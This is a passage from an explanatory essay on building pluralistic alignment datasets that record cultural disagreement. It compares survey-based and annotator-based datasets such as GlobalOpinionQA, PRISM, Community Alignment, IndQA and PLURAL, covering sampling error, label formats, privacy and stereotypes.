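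They can also say that five checks are better than none, and the evidence from CulturalBench supports them. Its annotators rejected or disagreed about more than 1,300 questions, whereas the two students per country who checked norms for CulturalPersonas approved nearly all of them and so gave no sign that they could tell good statements from bad. If five people each picked one of four options at random, at least four of them would agree only about 6 per cent of the time, so guessing does not explain most of the questions that CulturalBench kept.

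The answers could still be the product of stereotypes. Chiu and colleagues found that a program that ignored the question and picked the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name was right 40.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Many correct answers are the ones an outsider relying on stereotypes would choose. Such answers can be true, since Chinese people do use chopsticks, but agreement on them is weak evidence of local knowledge.

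BLEND partly answers this worry, because people in all 16 places answered the same questions. Their answers overlapped most between Indonesia and its province of West Java, between the United States and the United Kingdom, and between Spain and Mexico. They overlapped least between Northern Nigeria and places such as Greece and South Korea. Annotators could not have produced this pattern by merely saying what anyone would say.

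Money and access limit whom dataset builders can recruit. Chiu and colleagues report that Prolific had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh, and Acquaye and colleagues relied on volunteers because the major platforms were not accessible in Ghana. These limits hardly matter when the question is about a fact that everyone knows, but when it asks for an opinion, even recruiting every active Bangladeshi on the platform would leave the coverage bias in place. Of CulturalBench's annotators for South Asia, 92 per cent were under 40 and none was 60 or older.

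Most of these builders admit such limits. Myung and colleagues say that their annotators sometimes came from the same locality and may not fully represent their countries. Rao and colleagues say that the Cultural Atlas captures only the dominant narrative in each country, and Acquaye and colleagues warn that the views of the largest ethnic groups may have become the "correct" answers. A researcher who reads these caveats will use the data more carefully, but a developer who runs the test sees a score, not the caveats. The dataset still marks a Ghanaian answer wrong if it differs from the majority's.

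The defence therefore holds for public facts, openly taught rules and practices that nearly everyone follows, but not for private attitudes or for how many people would take offence. Two native speakers can confirm that Turks know the rule against throwing bread away. To learn whether most Turks would be strongly offended to see someone break it, a researcher would have to ask a few hundred randomly chosen Turks.

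## Building pluralistic alignment datasets that record disagreement

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train or evaluate AI systems to serve people with differing values, not one averaged set. It needs datasets that record disagreement. If researchers surveyed a few hundred Turks about throwing bread away, for example, opinion would probably divide, and a dataset that allows only one correct answer per question couldn't record that. How much disagreement a dataset needs to record depends on what the system should do with it.

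### Three aims and the evidence each needs

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. A model is Overton pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it, though developers may exclude some answers on other grounds, such as safety. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is steerably pluralistic if it answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a philosophy or a country's culture. It is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as people in a particular population do.

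Suppose 60 per cent of people in the invented country think a guest should refuse the first offer of food, and a traveller asks a chatbot what to do. An Overton pluralistic model would answer that many people there think guests should refuse, while many others see no need. A steerable model instructed to answer as an older villager might advise the traveller to refuse twice. A distributional model would answer "refuse" in about 60 out of 100 conversations and "accept" in the rest. That would be odd advice for a traveller but useful to a researcher who wants to test a questionnaire on simulated people before paying real ones.

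For the first aim, a dataset needs a list of the views that people hold. A panel of five people chosen at random has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one who thinks guests may accept at once, so it will usually find both common views, but it will usually miss a view held by one person in twenty. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends two measures for this aim. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the views it mentions that people really hold. A model that listed every imaginable opinion would have full coverage but poor validity.

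The same five people are almost useless for the third aim, matching a distribution. There is only a 35 per cent chance that exactly three of them will say "refuse", and any other result gives the wrong share. The developer needs a few hundred randomly chosen people, as a pollster would.

Steering needs evidence from the people whose perspective the model is adopting. If the five are students in the capital, they can't show how an older villager would answer. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may change its answer when a user names a group without getting closer to what the group thinks. They also show how a national average can hide this failure. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favour a policy. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the national share of 50 per cent right.

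### Four yeses out of five

Suppose a researcher asks five randomly chosen people in the invented country whether they think a guest ought to refuse, and four say yes. A dataset can store their answers in at least three ways.

| Stored as | Value | What a model would learn from this item |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | yes | Say yes with as much certainty as possible |
| Proportion | 0.8 | Give yes a probability of 80 per cent |
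| Estimate | mean 0.71, 95 per cent interval 0.36 to 0.96 | Yes is probably the commoner view, but its share is very uncertain |

In training, a model assigns some probability q to "yes" and receives a penalty that depends on the stored answer. The usual penalty for a hard label of "yes" is −ln q, which is smallest when q is 1, so the model learns nothing about the fifth person. With a proportion, the penalty becomes

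−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.8. The model now learns that some people disagree, but it treats the share in a tiny sample as the share in the country.

The estimate starts from a uniform prior, which treats every prevalence from 0 to 1 as equally likely before anyone answers. After k yeses from n people, Bayes' theorem gives an average prevalence of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

which here is 5/7, or 0.71. The interval is wide enough to include the true figure of 0.6. There is also an 11 per cent chance that yes is the minority's view, which neither the hard label nor the proportion reveals.

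However, a developer who puts only the mean into the penalty gets a model that outputs yes 71 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty disappears again. She can preserve it by training on the counts, with the penalty −4 ln q − ln(1 − q). On its own, this penalty is again smallest at 0.8, but it pulls the model there only weakly. Four yeses out of five are only 1.6 times as likely if the prevalence is 0.8 as if it is 0.6, so what the model has learned from similar questions can easily outweigh them. If 400 people out of 500 had said yes, the ratio would be more than 10¹⁹, and hardly anything could outweigh their answers.

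The interval accounts only for chance error, not coverage bias. If the researcher had asked the five what their neighbours think, 0.71 would estimate the share of people who believe the norm has support, which may differ greatly from the share who support it. A dataset therefore also has to store the wording of the question and how the researcher found the people who answered.

### Starting from existing surveys

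Developers can avoid recruiting anyone by using existing social science surveys. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey, together with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They then compared those shares with the probabilities a language model gave to the same answers.

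By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. It was also far more certain than people were. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 per cent, but 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose that answer.

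The surveys reach people whom an English-language website would miss. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15 per cent of a country's population speak as their first language. GlobalOpinionQA can therefore provide some evidence of national opinion, at least on the questions included in the surveys and at the time they were conducted. But because it stores only the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer, a user can't find out whether answers within a country differ by region, age or religion.

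### Linking ratings to the people who gave them

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating of a chatbot's reply to a profile of the person who gave it, under a pseudonymous identifier. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their background and values, then talked with chatbots about subjects they chose and rated the replies.

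The researchers could recruit samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity only in Britain and the United States, with about 300 people in each. Elsewhere they tried to balance the number of participants across world regions, and the number of men and women within each country. PRISM can therefore give a rough picture of opinion among British and American adults, though even those samples consist of people who do paid tasks online. It can show that people elsewhere disagree, but not what share of Kenyans or Indonesians hold a view.

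Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test how much it matters who chooses a model. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the matched samples, let each group pick its favourite among 21 models, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others rated poorly. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to be worse off. No model pleased everyone, and Americans who saw the most popular model's reply beside those of three others would be expected to prefer it only 45 per cent of the time.

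### What raters can choose from

Even a representative group of raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the raters' choices can't reveal this difference.

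Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies written to express different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 language models. When they answered in English, the models nearly always gave secular replies that stressed individual autonomy. Only 41 per cent of people's preferences fell within the range of the models' replies.

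To fix this, they asked one model for four replies at once that "represent diverse values". When models wrote each reply separately, a set of four included one with traditional values 15 per cent of the time on average. With the new instruction, the figure rose to 60 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. To rate its replies, they hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling platform in the same five countries, rather than using the 15,000 survey respondents. Of these annotators, 2,215 belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which the researchers deliberately avoid calling representative. The dataset therefore supports claims about national opinion less well than the survey does.

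Community Alignment records disagreement about individual prompts, because at least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 of them. But ten people are too few to estimate a reply's popularity precisely. If eight out of ten randomly chosen people prefer a reply, the 95 per cent interval for its popularity runs from 48 to 94 per cent.

### Experts who agree on an ideal answer

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, written by 261 experts, including journalists, scholars and artists. For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer and a weighted list of points that a good reply should include or avoid. Other experts reviewed the material, and the writers revised it until the reviewers approved. A model scores replies against the list.

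The experts resemble an ethnographer's key informants. A scholar of Odisha's temples can explain their architecture better than a thousand randomly chosen Indians could. But the experts' answers aren't evidence of how many Indians hold an opinion, and OpenAI doesn't present them as such. The finished questions also don't show whether reviewers disagreed about an ideal answer, since revision continued until they approved.

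OpenAI also kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. This makes the test hard, but a model can fail because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because the experts' answer is unusual or disputed. The filter may therefore favour questions with contestable answers when customs vary by caste or region. An expert panel could serve Overton pluralism well if its scoring points included each position that Indians take on a disputed custom.

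### Turning survey answers into training examples

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) convert answers from a large international survey into the format that developers use to train models. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the respondent would presumably prefer and one they would reject.

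*PLURAL* kept only survey questions about what people ought to do or value, and dropped those about personal habits and how the world is. In Bicchieri's terms, it records personal attitudes but not practices or expectations. Its roughly 500,000 examples all come from 2,000 people. For a yes-or-no question, 100 people per country give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the survey's usual national sample of at least 1,200. Generating more dilemmas from the same people doesn't reduce that margin.

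Training on one country's examples brought a small language model closer to that country's scores in a separate survey of managers. The average error fell by between 16 per cent (Japan) and 28 per cent (India). However, the trained models differed from each other much less than the countries did, preserving only about 18 per cent of the variation between countries. Another training method preserved 30 per cent, so the first method did not use all the information about national differences in the dataset.

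Agarwal and colleagues also asked 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies, and overall they chose the trained model's reply over the original model's about 66 per cent of the time. Another 72 people, in India and Brazil, preferred the trained model's reply to that of a model trained on Community Alignment 57 per cent of the time, a lead that could be due to chance. The researchers asked which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in the participants' country, a wording they chose because they couldn't recruit representative samples. But participants then had to judge their compatriots, as the men in the Riyadh hotel did, so the result partly measures agreement with what people believe about their country.

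| Dataset | Whose answers it contains | What it can show about a population |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues | Respondents to two international surveys | National shares, for the questions and years of the surveys |
| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 English speakers on Prolific | Rough shares for Britain and the United States; elsewhere, only that people differ |
| Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 hired annotators in five countries | Variety within each country, with only approximate shares |
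| IndQA, by OpenAI | 261 Indian experts | What experts consider a good answer, but no shares |
| PLURAL, by Agarwal and colleagues | 100 survey respondents in each of 20 countries, through model-written dilemmas | National attitudes to within about 10 points, if the dilemmas reflect the answers |

### More norms or more people per norm

With money for 2,500 answers, a researcher could ask five people about each of 500 norms or 100 people about each of 25. If half the population holds a norm, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five people and 5 points with 100. The second plan gives usable figures but covers only 25 of the 500 norms.

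Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this choice for tests that compare two AI models with human raters. Few datasets have many ratings per item, so they ran simulations based on real ones, including one with 107,620 items, each rated for toxicity by five people. They simulated human ratings and two models, one that matched the ratings closely and one that was slightly worse. Then they checked how reliably a statistical test could tell the models apart.

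For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the comparison between two models more reliable, even though it left fewer items. More raters per item helped most when the researchers measured how far each model was from people's average rating. When they counted how often one model came closer than the other, more items helped most, because a small change in the ratings rarely changes which model is closer.

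Earlier work on evaluating generated text gave conflicting advice about how many people should rate each item. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that common designs, such as three workers rating 100 items, were too small to detect many differences, and recommended more workers per item. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that studies comparing systems needed enough different annotators, but could do better by having only one annotator rate each summary.

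Part of the conflict disappears once the purpose is clear. Suppose a researcher wants a single average over many items, with N items and K answers to each. If all the answers are independent, the variance of that average is

(variance between items)/N + (variance between people)/(NK)

Someone building a record of norms on a fixed budget should cover fewer norms and ask more people about each. People look up norms one at a time, and the errors for other norms don't cancel the error in the one they need. Spreading answers thinly across many norms is better for estimating an average across norms. The budget fixes the total number of answers, so only covering more norms reduces the error in that average.

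She can also divide the budget unevenly. If twenty randomly chosen people all agree about a norm, at least 83 per cent of the population probably does too, so she can spend the remaining money on norms that divided the first twenty. Homan and colleagues caution that their calculations don't account for biased samples. The calculations also assume that every answer came from a different person, which is rarely true. *Forest vs Tree* (2025), a later paper by the same four researchers, extends the analysis to answers in categories, such as yes and no.

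### Whether demographic traits predict an answer

Dataset builders often record annotators' age, gender and education, hoping to explain why they disagree. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added components for these groups to models that predict how individual annotators will label toxic content. The additions didn't significantly improve the predictions. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of her group.

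*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reached a similar result with large language models. Training the models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did little to improve predictions of how they would rate a text, while training on each annotator's own annotations helped considerably more.

Groups may still differ in their opinions despite these results. In the earlier example of two countries where 70 and 50 per cent think a guest ought to refuse, someone who guesses "refuse" for everybody is right 60 per cent of the time, and knowing each person's country can't improve on that. But a record that left out country would hide the 20-point gap.

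A dataset should therefore include demographic traits so that users can check who took part, weight the sample and compare groups. To predict what one person thinks, a developer needs that person's answers to other questions. Community Alignment has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM. However, *PRISM-X* (2026) used PRISM for experiments on adapting models to individual users because PRISM links people's profiles to their ratings. Both prediction studies concern how people perceive texts. Region may well be better at predicting views on customs such as jallikattu, which people learn where they grow up.

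### Cost, privacy and stereotypes

Dataset builders who doubt they can afford to ask hundreds of people about everything need not spend much on wages. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for all 1,500 people. At that rate, 385 people could each answer 100 half-minute questions for about £2,900. Finding a random sample that includes villagers without internet access would cost far more. Using existing surveys avoids this expense, but they mostly cover values and politics, not table manners. Using language models is cheaper than surveying people, but the 2026 consensus analysis of the World Values Survey found that on some subjects the models' answers agreed with one another more than people's did.

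Privacy is harder to protect when a dataset keeps individuals' answers. A neighbour may recognise a person from her age, birthplace, religion and occupation, and then learn from the dataset that she rejects a norm the neighbour values. Kirk and colleagues removed names, searched for personal details and forbade users to identify participants, but they accept that some risk remains. Publishing only the counts for each group would be safer, but it would hide which answers came from the same person, and a person's other answers are the best basis for predicting her views. For questions that are dangerous to answer, a national estimate from the coin-toss method may be the most a researcher can responsibly publish. People with standing to speak for a group may also refuse to have some of its norms recorded.

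Recording answers by group can also encourage stereotypes. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults was morally acceptable. It assigned "morally unacceptable" a probability of less than 1 per cent by default, but 74 per cent when they asked how someone from Russia would answer. Only about 31 per cent of Russians had chosen that answer, roughly the same share as among Americans. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

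Better data would expose this error, since the survey shows that Russians and Americans hardly differ on this point. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise testing models on questions where groups agree as well as where they differ. But dividing people into smaller groups can make some groups appear to disagree purely by chance. If a survey of 1,000 people sorts them into 40 combinations of age, sex and religion, each group has 25 members on average, and the margin of error for a group that size is about 20 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

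### When the majority's norm is harmful

*PLURAL* copies its respondents' values, whatever they are. If a respondent said that bribery was justifiable, or that men had more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies defending that position. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to do with such values. They also found that training hardly changed how strongly the models favoured gender equality. They suggest this may be because matching some countries' values would conflict with the models' earlier safety training.

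Sorensen and colleagues list as a limitation of the third aim that a model that imitates the distribution of people's views will express harmful views as often as people hold them. They suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, but then somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it.

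Suppose a good survey finds that 70 per cent of people in a country think a husband may forbid his wife to take a job. A chatbot should give this figure to a researcher who asks about opinion there, however unpleasant it is. A woman in that country who asks whether to accept a job offer may also want to know it, so that she can anticipate how people will react. But the figure isn't a reason for her to obey a husband who forbids it, or for the chatbot to advise her to. If the dataset recorded only what people assume their neighbours think, the chatbot might exaggerate the opposition she faces, as most of the men in Riyadh did.
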